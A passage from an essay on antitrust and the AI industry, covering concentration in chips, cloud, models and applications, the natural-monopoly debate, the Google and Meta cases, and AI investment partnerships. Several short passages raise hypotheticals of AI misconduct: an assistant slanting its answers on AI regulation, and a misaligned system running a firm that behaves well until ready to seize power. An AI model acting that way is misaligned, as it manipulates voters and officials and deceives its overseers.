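Hovenkamp thinks antitrust is the wrong tool for limiting a company's political influence because it can do so only by making the company poorer. He prefers laws that regulate political activity directly. He expects the parts of a broken-up company to lobby together, which he says would be lawful because competitors have a right to petition the government jointly.

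He concedes that such laws face large constitutional obstacles. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld the right of corporations to spend money on elections, so these laws, though the better tool, are largely unavailable for now. Campaign Legal Center thinks that better disclosure and stricter enforcement of super PACs' independence would help, but that a real solution requires overturning the legal framework that allows unlimited spending.

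Hovenkamp answers that the Court would show the same hostility to an antitrust law with a political purpose. He also argues that it may not matter whether the Congress of 1890 wanted to curb the trusts' political power, since courts cannot give effect to a purpose that the Constitution forbids.

That objection does not apply to measures that lawmakers can defend on economic grounds. McCarty and Shahshahani, who are skeptical of political antitrust, note that tougher merger review, large cases against major companies and greater use of breakups could be sound economic policy. Any political benefit would then be a by-product. Under this approach, the political argument could not justify any action that the economic argument did not already support, so it would be of little use against a dangerous firm whose customers were better off.

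In a post about their merger study, Cowgill and colleagues suggest a way to bring some political harm within the consumer welfare standard. If a merged company obtains a rule that shuts out competing products, buyers face higher prices or fewer choices. This adds to the merger's direct harm, so an analyst who counts only the direct harm will underestimate the total. The logic is sound, but a court would have to predict which laws the merged company would seek and whether it would get them. Judges are unlikely to estimate the harm from such laws, since they already hesitate to put a value on products that haven't been invented.

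Critics of political antitrust also fear that it would create new opportunities for lobbying. Their usual example is the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which restricts the discounts that suppliers may give to large buyers. A wholesale grocers' association championed the law, and Herbert Hovenkamp treats it as a case of an interest group using antitrust to protect itself from competition. An AI company might similarly support a size cap set just above its own revenue and below its rival's.

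Hovenkamp's case for direct regulation is strong in principle when a company spends money on politics, because the spending can be traced and much of it comes from rich individuals whom antitrust cannot reach. His case is weaker when a company's power comes from being a ministry's only supplier. A competitor could change that, but a law on campaign contributions could not.

### What lobbying records leave out

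Lobbying is only one of the ways economic power can become political leverage. McCarty and Shahshahani list others that their data don't cover, including public relations campaigns, jobs for former officials and the "structural power" that businesses have when politicians depend on their investment and employment. They think firms are unlikely to just use these instead of lobbying, because research suggests that different forms of political influence tend to occur together. That research concerns ordinary companies, and AI may change the relationship in several ways.

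Persuasion is the clearest case of political influence that lobbying disclosure rules may miss. If a company's AI assistant slanted its answers about AI regulation, the company would probably have nothing to disclose, because it would not have paid anyone to contact an official. The same would be true if officials used the assistant to draft a bill.

AI could also make conventional lobbying cheaper. Much of the work is reading bills, preparing arguments and tracking what legislators want, all of which AI systems can do. If a company used them to do five times as much lobbying on the same budget, a researcher who measured influence by reported spending would find no change. If a misaligned system running a firm behaved well until it was ready to seize power, as Carlsmith fears, the firm's lobbying record could be empty during the years when a warning would be most useful.

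A company can have political power without persuading anyone if the government depends on its products. In June 2026 the Commerce Department could order Anthropic to withdraw its models because the country could manage without them for a few weeks. If the army and the tax office had been unable to manage, officials would probably have decided against the order without hearing from the company, regardless of how much it had spent on lobbying.

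## Whether the AI industry is concentrated

Whether a government could manage without one AI company depends on how many others could replace it. Structuralists would judge this by market shares. But the AI industry is several markets, each supplying the next, and some are far more concentrated than others.

### Chips, cloud, models and applications

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into four layers. Specialized chips do the calculations. Cloud companies fill data centers with these chips and rent them out. Developers use the rented chips to train models, which are general-purpose systems that produce text, code or images. Applications such as ChatGPT let customers use the models.

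Chips are the most concentrated layer. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, put Nvidia's share of AI chips at 80 to 92 percent, depending on the segment. Nvidia designs its chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Developers have written a great deal of software for Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, and would have to rework it to use other chips. Google's own chips are becoming a credible alternative.

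Amazon had 30 percent of the world cloud computing market in mid-2025, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent. A newcomer needs enormous capital and, increasingly, a connection to an overloaded electricity grid. Customers rarely leave, because they would have to rebuild their systems and often pay a fee to take their data out. Narechania and Sitaraman cite businesses that would not switch even for a 20 percent discount.

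The model layer has turned out more competitive than Küsters and Kullas expected. In 2024 they described it as a winner-takes-most market, but two years later they found several serious competitors, with open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) close behind. The applications layer has many firms, but Google and Microsoft can add AI to products people already use, and users cannot take their history with one assistant to another.

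| Layer | Shares of the leading firms | Herfindahl-Hirschman index from those shares alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia 80–92% | 6,400–8,464 |
| Cloud | Amazon 30%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | 1,469 |
| Models, for writing code | Anthropic 42%, OpenAI 21% | 2,205 |
| Applications | No overall figure | – |

If no other cloud provider has more than 5 percent of the market, the rest add at most 185 points to the index. That leaves cloud computing below 1,800, the threshold US agencies use for a highly concentrated market. Coding models are above it. But Anthropic gained its lead in coding within a couple of years and could lose it as quickly, while the same three companies have led cloud computing for much longer. Because the index measures shares at one moment, a market whose leader could soon change can appear more worrying than one with long-established leaders.

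The best recent evidence on models comes from *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. It counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. It also tracks an "economic frontier" of models that offer the highest quality available at their price. The number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and a model typically stays there for only a few months. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic, and nearly all the leading models come from the United States or China.

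A model can be on this frontier without being among the most capable. If one model scores 60 on a test and costs $1 for a given amount of text, and another scores 90 and costs $20, both may be on it. A bank that wants cheap summaries then has a choice of suppliers, even though an army that needs the strongest model may have only one.

### Why AI might be a natural monopoly

Competition among models might not last if the industry is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two could. Let C(Q) be the cost of supplying a quantity Q, and split Q into any two smaller quantities, Q1 and Q2. The condition is:

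C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

AI seems to meet this condition because a developer pays for training once, however many people use the model. Suppose training costs $1 billion and answering all the market's questions costs $5 billion. One firm could serve the whole market for $6 billion, while two firms sharing it would spend $7 billion because each would have to train a model. If the two sold identical answers and cut prices until they covered only the $5 billion, neither would recover its training cost. A firm that expected this might never enter.

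Narechania and Sitaraman also argue that the first successful product attracts users, whose questions and reactions give the developer data to improve it, which attracts more users. They conclude that in some fields, perhaps many, only one or a few models are likely to survive. They expect companies strong in one layer to use that strength in the next. Google, for example, has its own chips, cloud, data, models and applications.

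Narechania and Sitaraman remain concerned about concentration despite the availability of open-weight models. A start-up that downloads a free model still has to rent computing power from the same few cloud companies, and the model's license may limit the start-up's growth. Llama's license, for example, requires Meta's permission for products with more than 700 million users. Narechania and Sitaraman also fear that concentration would give a few companies outsized influence over information and politics, and that waiting to act would let those companies entrench that influence.

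Their argument has held up well for chips and cloud computing, but less well for models, where the number of serious developers has grown since they wrote.

Korinek and Vipra are more cautious. In September 2023 they described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models. But digital platforms also competed fiercely and at a loss for years in the 2000s before a few winners began to earn monopoly profits.

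Korinek and Vipra think some of the forces behind that outcome are weaker in AI. Unlike a social network, ChatGPT does not become much more valuable to each user when others join. User data helps, but it is not the main source of better models. Rising training costs worry them more. Spending on computing for leading models has roughly tripled each year, and a market of a given size can support fewer firms as that cost grows.

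Suppose customers pay developers a total of $30 billion a year above running costs, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $5 billion. The market can support six developers. If the $30 billion doubles each year while the $5 billion triples, it can support four after one year and only two after two years. If the growth rates were reversed, the number of developers could rise. Korinek and Vipra don't claim to know whether customer payments or frontier costs will grow faster, so they conclude only that the market may tip toward monopoly.

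### The argument that followers catch up

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that critics exaggerate the importance of training costs. They compare the cost of training with the size of the market, using figures much like the $1 billion and $5 billion above. A second developer would raise the industry's total cost by only 17 percent. If a railroad spent $5 billion on track and $1 billion on running trains, a second line would raise the total by 83 percent.

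This is a good reason to think duplication in AI is affordable, but it doesn't quite rule out a natural monopoly, because $6 billion is still less than $7 billion. Goldstein and Salib also point out that a factory making ping-pong balls eventually reaches capacity, and then a second firm might expand supply as cheaply as the first. A trained model has no such limit, since its developer can copy it onto as many chips as it can obtain.

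Their stronger argument is that other companies catch up quickly. A few companies compete to have the best model, but others regularly release models that would have been the best six months earlier, and many of these are free. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that cost $1 billion would cost about $595 million after six months and $125 million after two years.

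Falling costs alone would therefore not let a follower catch up in six months at a small fraction of the price. Goldstein and Salib also rely on the pattern that each further improvement in a model takes a much larger increase in computing. Suppose ten times as much computing cuts a model's errors by a fifth. A follower that uses a tenth as much computing as the leader will then have a model that makes 25 errors for every 20 the leader's makes, and many customers will accept that for a lower price.

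GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, while the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better model, V3, in late 2024 for just over $5 million. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure excludes the research that made training so cheap. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure also excludes research, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek did. The comparison supports them on the cost of catching up with leading developers, but it is weaker evidence about the cost of developing a leading model.

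They also argue that the data advantage has shrunk because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers need good problems and virtual environments for the model to practice in more than they need records of what users typed. Narechania and Sitaraman, by contrast, had listed reinforcement learning among the methods that would favor the company with the most users.

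Goldstein and Salib seem to be right about mathematics and programming, but the answer is less clear for work that a computer cannot easily check. They concede that user data might matter again if, for example, a model learned an electrician's trade by guiding people through real repairs. A company whose agents already worked inside thousands of businesses would then have a head start.

Finally, Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power is useful. They draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, which suggests that firms innovate most when they face enough competition to push them but can still profit from their inventions. The leading AI companies may be close to that point, because they can charge extra for a new model until competitors match it, and then they need another. Goldstein and Salib therefore think that even if AI were a natural monopoly, the best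 policy might be to do nothing for now.

That conclusion depends on the leaders' advantage being temporary. It also concerns what buyers gain from innovation, whereas someone worried about political power might prefer slower progress to give governments more time to respond. Goldstein and Salib sympathize with a similar argument about the dangers of advanced AI, but treat it as separate from market power.

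Barnett (2026) points out in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that Nokia and BlackBerry once looked unbeatable in mobile phones, until Apple's and Google's systems reduced them to insignificance. But a market can stay concentrated after its leaders change, as this one did. Apple's and Google's systems now run nearly all smartphones.

Customers may also be slower to switch than Goldstein and Salib's argument requires. Küsters and Kullas describe a study of OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many competing models. Closed models, which customers can use only on the owner's terms, accounted for 80 percent of usage, although their average price was six times that of open models. Users often chose closed models even when an open one was cheaper and scored better on tests. OpenRouter handles only about 1 percent of the world market,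 and some users may have had other reasons for their choice, such as security. Still, if this behavior is widespread, a company can keep charging more long after its rivals have caught up.

### Unreleased models and AI that builds AI

The six-month estimate is based on evidence from 2024 and 2025. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, are still some months behind the best public ones. This fits Goldstein and Salib's account, and it means that most businesses could switch from a supplier to a slightly older model if they had to.

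A few months' difference between models can matter much more to a government than to ordinary customers. If the newest model can find flaws in military software that last spring's model would miss, a defense ministry cannot simply use the older one. The newest model's supplier might then have great leverage over the ministry, even while ordinary customers have plenty of choice.

The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so comparisons between public models understate their lead. If a company uses a model internally for four months before selling it, and a follower matches it six months after its release, the follower is ten months behind. The OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models could favor large companies in fields such as cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. The OECD's count of frontier developers covers only models on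 the market, so it could keep rising even as the leaders' unreleased models moved further ahead.

The gap could widen because AI helps to build AI, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. A laboratory with better internal models can develop the next ones faster, and those then help it even more. In 2024 AI produced over a quarter of Google's new code, and as of late 2026 it writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

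Suppose a leader is six months ahead, and its internal models let it work one and a half times as fast as its nearest rival. In two years the leader will make as much progress as the rival would in three, so its lead will grow from six months to eighteen, measured at the rival's pace. Korinek and Vipra think this feedback loop could end in a monopoly, but only if further progress does not become difficult too quickly.

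Rivals also have AI tools, so using AI for research widens a leader's advantage only if it speeds up the leader more than them. While the leader sells its best model, rivals can use it in their own research if the terms of use allow. A leader that keeps the model to itself removes this check. So far, using AI to speed up AI research has not visibly produced a runaway winner, and the number of developers at the frontier grew during the years when AI took over much of the programming. But this evidence comes from public products, so it would show a runaway leader only after that leader chose to sell what it had.

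### Low prices and large losses

The leading companies' finances don't look like those of monopolists. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the previous quarter (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). OpenAI was therefore spending about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

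OpenAI has also lost its early lead. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI, together with the Microsoft services that used its models, had 69 percent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reportedly had revenue of about $17 billion, well above OpenAI's. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, cautions that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. The true gap is probably smaller, but Anthropic has clearly become a competitor of similar size.

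Buyers have benefited from lower prices. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. But the index measures the price of a given amount of text, and agents process far more text than chatbots do. If the price falls by 80 percent and an agent uses ten times as much text to do a job, the bill for that job doubles. The customer may still be better off if the agent does the work better or saves an employee's time, but a court looking only at prices could conclude either that customers had gained or that they had lost.

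Large operating losses are not enough to show predatory pricing. *Brooke Group* requires proof of both pricing below cost and likely recoupment, and the losses don't prove either. Goldstein and Salib think AI companies' losses probably come mostly from spending on research and growth, so the price of an answer may well cover the cost of producing it. And if followers catch up within months, a company that raised its prices would lose customers before it had recovered much.

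Investors evidently expect AI companies to earn large profits. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that Anthropic hoped to list its shares at $1.4 trillion. To give investors an 8 percent return, a company worth $1.25 trillion must eventually earn about $100 billion a year. The valuation is consistent with earning that money either by charging high prices in a market the company controls or by making a tiny profit per sale on an enormous volume.

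A company that has never made a profit can also spend heavily on political influence, as long as investors keep funding it. OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, about as much as it lost every half hour in the third quarter.

### Powerful firms with thin margins

Goldstein and Salib imagine a future in which competition continues and the world economy grows by 10 percent a year, reaching $672 trillion in 2045. Four AI companies have automated about 6 percent of the economy, and each has revenue of $10 trillion a year. Competition keeps their profit margins at 1 percent, about the same as those of American grocery stores. Each company makes a profit of $100 billion a year, a smaller share of the world economy than Google earns today, and most of the benefit goes to everyone else.

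These companies have no monopoly power in the scenario, yet Goldstein and Salib call them "immensely powerful" and say little about where the power would come from. Some of it could come from profit. One percent of one company's profit would be $1 billion, about 27 times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together have spent on federal lobbying since the start of 2024.

More influence could come from spending. Each company would spend $9.9 trillion a year on chips, electricity and other inputs, and would decide which regions got its data centers. A governor who wanted a data center would be reluctant to offend the company. Thin profit margins would not reduce this kind of influence or stop a company from slanting the answers its AI gave to voters and officials.

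The threat to cut off a customer fits the scenario less well. If a ministry could easily switch suppliers, the threat would be empty, and if it couldn't, the supplier would have market power over it. But the four companies might all want the same thing, such as a weaker liability law. The ministry could then replace any one of them but couldn't manage if all four cut it off, even if they had never agreed on a price.

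A firm could therefore have a great deal of political power without market power, and the consumer welfare standard would find nothing wrong with it. Measuring concentration would help only with some of the danger. Suppose that forty companies did the same work instead of four:

| | Four companies | Forty companies |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of each | $10 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Profit of each | $100 billion | $10 billion |
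| Prices | Barely above cost | Barely above cost |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 2,500 | 250 |
| Share of the economy automated | 6% | 6% |

The forty companies are safer, as the index correctly shows, if the danger is one owner with too much money or too large an audience. But if the danger is that the state no longer needs its workers, or that all the companies' AI systems share a hidden fault, the two cases are equally bad.

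Easy entry could make a shared fault more likely. The cheapest way to start an AI company is to build on an existing model, so a market with forty sellers might contain only two or three different systems, which an index that counts sellers would not show. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that when an industry relies on one or two models, every application built on them inherits their flaws.

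## How courts and agencies have judged AI firms

The American antitrust rulings that matter most for AI companies so far concern older businesses, Google's search engine and Meta's social networks. AI changed both markets while the cases were still in court. This gave the judge in the Google case a reason to impose milder remedies, and it helped Meta win outright.

### Google's search monopoly

In October 2020 the Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google under section 2 of the Sherman Act. Google was paying browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default on their products, and it paid them more than $26 billion in 2021. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that the contracts had illegally maintained Google's monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results. In the US District Court for the District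 of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies, he wrote that half of all American searches went through defaults that the contracts covered, and that Google's share of searches had grown from 80 percent in 2009 to 89.2 percent in 2020. Search engines learn from what people type and click, so the contracts also denied rivals the data they needed to improve.

Mehta reasoned from both market structure and harm to buyers, in this case advertisers. Extracts from the 2024 ruling in the Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* show that Google charged advertisers more than the competitive price and gave them less information about the searches behind their ads. Users paid nothing and got the best search engine available, so the finding about search itself depended on Google's dominant share and on how the contracts stopped rivals from becoming good enough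 to win users. This part of the ruling fits Khan's idea of protecting competition as a process well, although Mehta reached it using the test for exclusionary conduct that an appeals court had applied to Microsoft in 2001.

No witness at the liability trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots. He doubted that any established search engine could compete with Google to be Safari's default, but thought that companies like OpenAI and Perplexity might.

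Mehta extended the remedy to AI so that Google could not repeat its conduct there. AI companies that plan to compete with search engines can qualify for Google's data, and Google may not sign exclusive contracts for its Gemini app. But Mehta refused most of the tougher measures.

| Proposed measure | Mehta's decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exclusive contracts for search, Chrome and AI apps | Ordered | Frees partners to deal with rivals |
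| Sharing of search index and user data | Ordered in narrower form | Reduces an advantage that Google gained illegally |
| Supplying search results and ads to rivals | Ordered, largely on commercial terms | Helps rivals while they build their own technology |
| Sale of the Chrome browser | Refused | Weak causal link; likely harm to users |
| Later sale of Android if competition did not recover | Refused | No evidence that it would work |
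| Ban on payments to distributors | Refused for now | Risk to partners and consumers |
| Reporting of Google's investments | Refused | Unrelated to the violation |

A sale of Chrome would have been the remedy closest to a breakup. About 20 percent of American searches go through Chrome's default search setting, and the government's economist, Tasneem Chipty, estimated that a sale would shift 7 percent of the market to rivals. Precedent requires a clearer causal link between illegal conduct and monopoly before a court may restructure a company, and Mehta found that Google's quality and investment had also contributed to its dominance. Because Chrome relies on Google's infrastructure, he expected a sale to make the browser worse and cause "a loss of consumer welfare".

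Consumer welfare also counted against banning the payments at the heart of the case. Mehta accepted that a ban could open the market. But Apple might keep Google as its default anyway to avoid annoying customers, and Google would then save tens of billions of dollars. Mozilla feared that losing the money could put its Firefox browser out of business. Mehta also cited a study by the economist Hunt Allcott and others, which modeled the effects of making Microsoft's Bing the default on desktop browsers. Google would lose a good deal of market share, but consumer surplus would fall sharply because many inattentive users who preferred Google would stay with Bing.

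Chipty agreed that consumers might lose at first. She expected them to gain in the long run as more products appeared, but could not say how long that would take. If a ban cost consumers $4 billion a year for three years and then benefited them by $2 billion a year, they would break even after nine years. Mehta's judgment lasts six years, and consumers would still be $6 billion behind when it ended. A judge who wants to be fairly sure that consumers will gain soon will seldom order such a change, even against a company that has broken the law.

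The hundreds of billions of dollars going into generative AI also reassured Mehta. Google's new competitors had more money and better technology than almost any search company in decades, so he hoped Google could not simply outbid them. He said he would reconsider a payment ban if competition did not recover.

Google appealed in January 2026. In *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026) argued on the company's behalf that people use Google because they want to. The government's cross-appeal asks for the payment ban but not for the sale of Chrome. The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) argues that a court must first ensure that its remedy restores competition, and may consider harm to others only when choosing among remedies that would do so. It also warns that Google could use its monopoly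 profits to suppress the new threat from AI companies. The Department is closer to structuralism here than Mehta was, since it puts opening the market ahead of sparing consumers short-term losses.

The DOJ and Google both asked the appeals court to hear argument as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They disagree about how to carry out the existing remedy. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google complained the government wants measures well beyond what Mehta had in mind.

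Judge Leonie Brinkema reached a similar result in a separate case about the software Google uses to place advertising on websites. She found in 2025 that Google had monopolized illegally, but in September 2026 she declined to break up the business. The Department of Justice (2026) called her order substantial relief because it requires Google's products to work closely with those of rivals. Vaheesan (2026) complains in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that two judges have now ruled against Google and left it with its "dangerous competitive weapons".

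Vaheesan is right that the remedies are mild compared with the findings. Still, the search remedy might help AI companies more than a sale of Chrome would have, since an AI company needs good search results for its assistant and might gain nothing if Chrome changed hands. Mehta weighed competition, the interests of Google's partners and the welfare of consumers when he granted or refused the main measures. Google's political influence played no part in his reasons.

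### Why the FTC lost against Meta

In December 2020 the FTC sued Facebook (now Meta) for buying two potential rivals, Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC had reviewed the Instagram deal in 2012 and allowed it. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025, without deciding whether the purchases had been anticompetitive. He held in his *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) that the FTC had to prove Meta had a monopoly at the time of trial. The statute that lets the agency seek an injunction covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and he read it to exclude past violations.

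The FTC claimed that Meta had a monopoly in "personal social networking", a market of apps for keeping up with friends that consisted of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Meta argued that it also competed with TikTok and YouTube, and Boasberg agreed, largely because Meta's apps had changed. Americans spent only 17 percent of their Facebook time and 7 percent of their Instagram time looking at content from friends. They mostly watched short videos by strangers, which an AI system chose much as TikTok's does.

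An example with invented numbers shows why this decided the case. Suppose Americans spend 80 hours on Meta's apps for every 20 on Snapchat and 150 on TikTok and YouTube combined. Meta then has 80 percent of the market for apps used to keep up with friends, but 32 percent of the wider one. Its revenue, audience and lobbying budget are the same under either definition.

The FTC also tried to prove harm to users directly. Because the apps are free, it argued that Meta had in effect raised the price by lowering quality, for example by showing more ads and fewer posts from friends. Boasberg answered that the ads had become more relevant and that friends were simply posting less. He was impressed by an experiment in which Instagram withheld its short videos from some users, and those who had the videos spent almost 50 percent more time in the app. Time spent is a doubtful measure of an app's worth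 to people, who can spend hours on things they regret, but the FTC had little evidence that was better. Meta's high profits did not persuade him either, since good management or successful risk-taking could also explain them.

Politics came up in the case only as a source of noise in survey data. The FTC relied on surveys in which users' opinion of Meta had fallen. Boasberg pointed out that opinion fell both when Facebook blocked posts about protests against COVID lockdowns and when it left up Donald Trump's criticism of the Black Lives Matter protests, and he thought neither reaction had anything to do with the quality of the product. That reasoning is sensible if the aim is to detect a hidden price increase. But in both cases Facebook was deciding which political messages millions of people would see, and structuralists worry about that kind of power.

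Easterbrook's supporters can point to TikTok, which became a competitor without any antitrust order. It arrived in the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million monthly users there by early 2025. Structuralists can reply that Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp removed two independent companies, and that Meta kept both because the case took so long, since a judge ruling in 2016 would have seen a market without TikTok.

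The FTC appealed in January 2026. It argues that Boasberg should have assessed Meta's power as of the date the agency sued, as Koenig (2026) reports in *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*. If the appeals court agrees, companies will have less to gain from a slow trial. The court had not scheduled argument by August 27, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Meta.

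### How AI partnerships avoid merger review

Merger review is meant to avoid such delays, but the largest technology companies have gained influence over leading AI laboratories without buying them. An investor can take a minority stake in a laboratory, which may agree to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud services and to give the investor an exclusive license to its technology. Or the investor can hire a start-up's staff and license its models, leaving a company that is independent mainly on paper. Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection in 2024.

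Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, counts eight such transactions that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023. The authorities found that nearly all of them fell outside merger law. They generally must first show that one company has gained enough power over another's decisions, and most of the deals do not give a company that much power.

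Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy through its investment, its license and its role as exclusive supplier of computing. But it concluded that this influence fell short of control. OpenAI had found other investors, and Microsoft had given up its exclusive role in return for a right of first refusal, the first chance to supply any new computing OpenAI needed. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right too, and disclosed a stake of about 27 percent.

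Vaithyanathan sees this as dependence in a new form. Events have supported the CMA somewhat more than that view suggests, because OpenAI is freer to choose its suppliers than it was. Even so, the CMA's reasoning shows that neither antitrust test contributes much at this stage, because officials who find no control do not go on to consider buyers' welfare or market structure.

Authorities have found it easier to bring deals under merger review when a company hires away a start-up's staff. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger and then approved it. Brazil's authority ordered a review because the deal resembled an ordinary acquisition in substance.

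American law covers more deals, because section 7 of the Clayton Act applies to purchases of even part of another company's stock. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the chemical company du Pont had violated section 7 by buying a 23 percent stake in General Motors, a customer for du Pont's paints and fabrics, even though it had acquired most of the stock about forty years earlier. Microsoft likewise supplies a company in which it holds a large minority stake. To challenge that stake, the government would have to show probable harm to competition, but not that Microsoft controls the company.

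In early 2024, the FTC demanded information from five companies about their AI partnerships, and in January 2025 its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The investors had obtained rights to revenue or profits, some influence over the laboratories' decisions, and commitments from the laboratories to buy their cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for laboratories to change suppliers, reduce other developers' access to computing and skilled engineers, and give the investors confidential information about companies they also compete with. These are mostly structural concerns about dependence and access, though each could lead to worse or more expensive products.

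The report did not find any of the deals unlawful. The only other American step in Vaithyanathan's August 2026 survey of enforcement was a Senate inquiry into an agreement between Nvidia and Groq, a chip start-up. Mehta also refused to make Google report its investments, which would have been one way to watch for new deals.

Vaithyanathan concedes that a stricter rule, broad enough to catch dispersed influence, would also catch ordinary investment. Amazon and Google helped pay for Anthropic's growth into a serious competitor of OpenAI, so a ban on such stakes might have left the market more concentrated. Officials could limit the terms that create dependence, such as exclusive supply, without banning the investment. The partnerships may also lead a government worried about leverage to believe that it has two independent suppliers when both run on the same company's computers.

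### Quick action over WhatsApp

Authorities outside the United States have moved much faster when a company shut AI rivals out of a product it already controlled. In late 2025, Meta announced new terms that kept rival AI assistants off WhatsApp's service for businesses. In January 2026, Brazil ordered Meta to suspend the terms, as Vaithyanathan recounts. By June, Meta was offering access for a fee, which the European Commission considered equivalent to a ban. The Commission feared that Meta would entrench itself in the market for AI assistants, so it ordered Meta to restore free access while its investigation continued.

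The Commission's reasoning was mainly structural, since it acted without waiting for users to pay more or rivals to disappear. Italy's authority, which had issued a similar order, also cited likely harm to customers. Political power again played no evident part. Early orders carry a greater risk of error because officials act before they have all the evidence. Here a mistake would be fairly easy to correct. If Meta eventually wins, it will have lost some fees and some advantage over its rivals, whereas a company that has sold its browser cannot easily get it back.

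### The American agencies' present standard

The 2023 Merger Guidelines, which the agencies' new leadership kept in February 2025, appear to remain in force. The Department of Justice cited them in its Google brief of October 2026. Keeping the guidelines does not make the present agencies neo-Brandeisian. In April 2025 Gail Slater, then head of the Department's Antitrust Division, described its policy as "America First Antitrust". She spoke of protecting people's liberty from private as well as government power, but also of following the statutes and precedent.

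In court, the Department has made more conventional arguments. In its Google brief, it argues that even a company with the best product at the best price has no right to hinder its rivals through exclusionary contracts. This approach protects the competitive process, but the Department must still show misconduct.

American Affairs' *Antitrust in the Digital Age*, written while Khan chaired the FTC, contrasts the Justice Department's consumer-welfare cases against Google and Apple with what it regards as the FTC's neo-Brandeisian ones. It notes that the FTC failed to stop Microsoft from buying the game company Activision or Meta from buying Within, which makes virtual-reality fitness apps. In both cases judges wanted better evidence that competition would suffer. The Meta monopoly case doesn't fit this contrast well, because the FTC filed it before Khan arrived and much of the trial was about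 whether users were getting a worse product, which is a consumer-welfare question.

### The argument from rivalry with China

Takigawa and Radic argue that competition with China has strengthened the consumer welfare standard. Governments now see innovation, productivity and technological leadership as sources of national strength, and consumer-welfare analysis already gives weight to the first two. Some of America's main advantages in AI depend on very large companies, so the country could lose its lead under a policy that treats size as suspect. Takigawa and Radic see Europe moving the same way. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness identified a lack of scale as a central weakness, and the European Commission's draft merger guidelines increasingly treat scale as compatible with innovation.

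They dispute the idea that size is a problem in itself, but they would still act against exclusionary conduct and do not want antitrust officials to protect national champions.

Structuralists answer that a country stays ahead by making its companies compete. Khan made this argument in a 2024 speech, citing Boeing as a warning. Boeing became America's only maker of large passenger jets after a merger in 1997, and its later failures harmed an industry that the country could not easily replace. She also credited the antitrust cases against IBM and AT&T with making room for new technology companies.

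Both sides can find support in the AI industry. High training costs favor scale, but OpenAI and Anthropic were small when they began to challenge Google. The evidence so far supports having several large competitors, and neither a general suspicion of size nor a willingness to let one company take over would produce that market.

The China argument is also hard to reconcile with the usual defense of the consumer welfare standard, that it keeps politics out of antitrust, because national strength is a political aim. A merger could make the country stronger and its consumers poorer, and Takigawa and Radic's case for the standard works only when what strengthens the country also benefits consumers. If officials come to believe that they need a particular company to stay ahead of China, the company gains political leverage. Any such leverage did not stop the Commerce Department from forcing Anthropic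 to withdraw its best models in June 2026.

### How long the cases took

| Matter | From conduct to outcome | Outcome | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search, US | About 2009 to 2025 | Limited remedy; appeals pending | Structure, exclusion and harm to advertisers |
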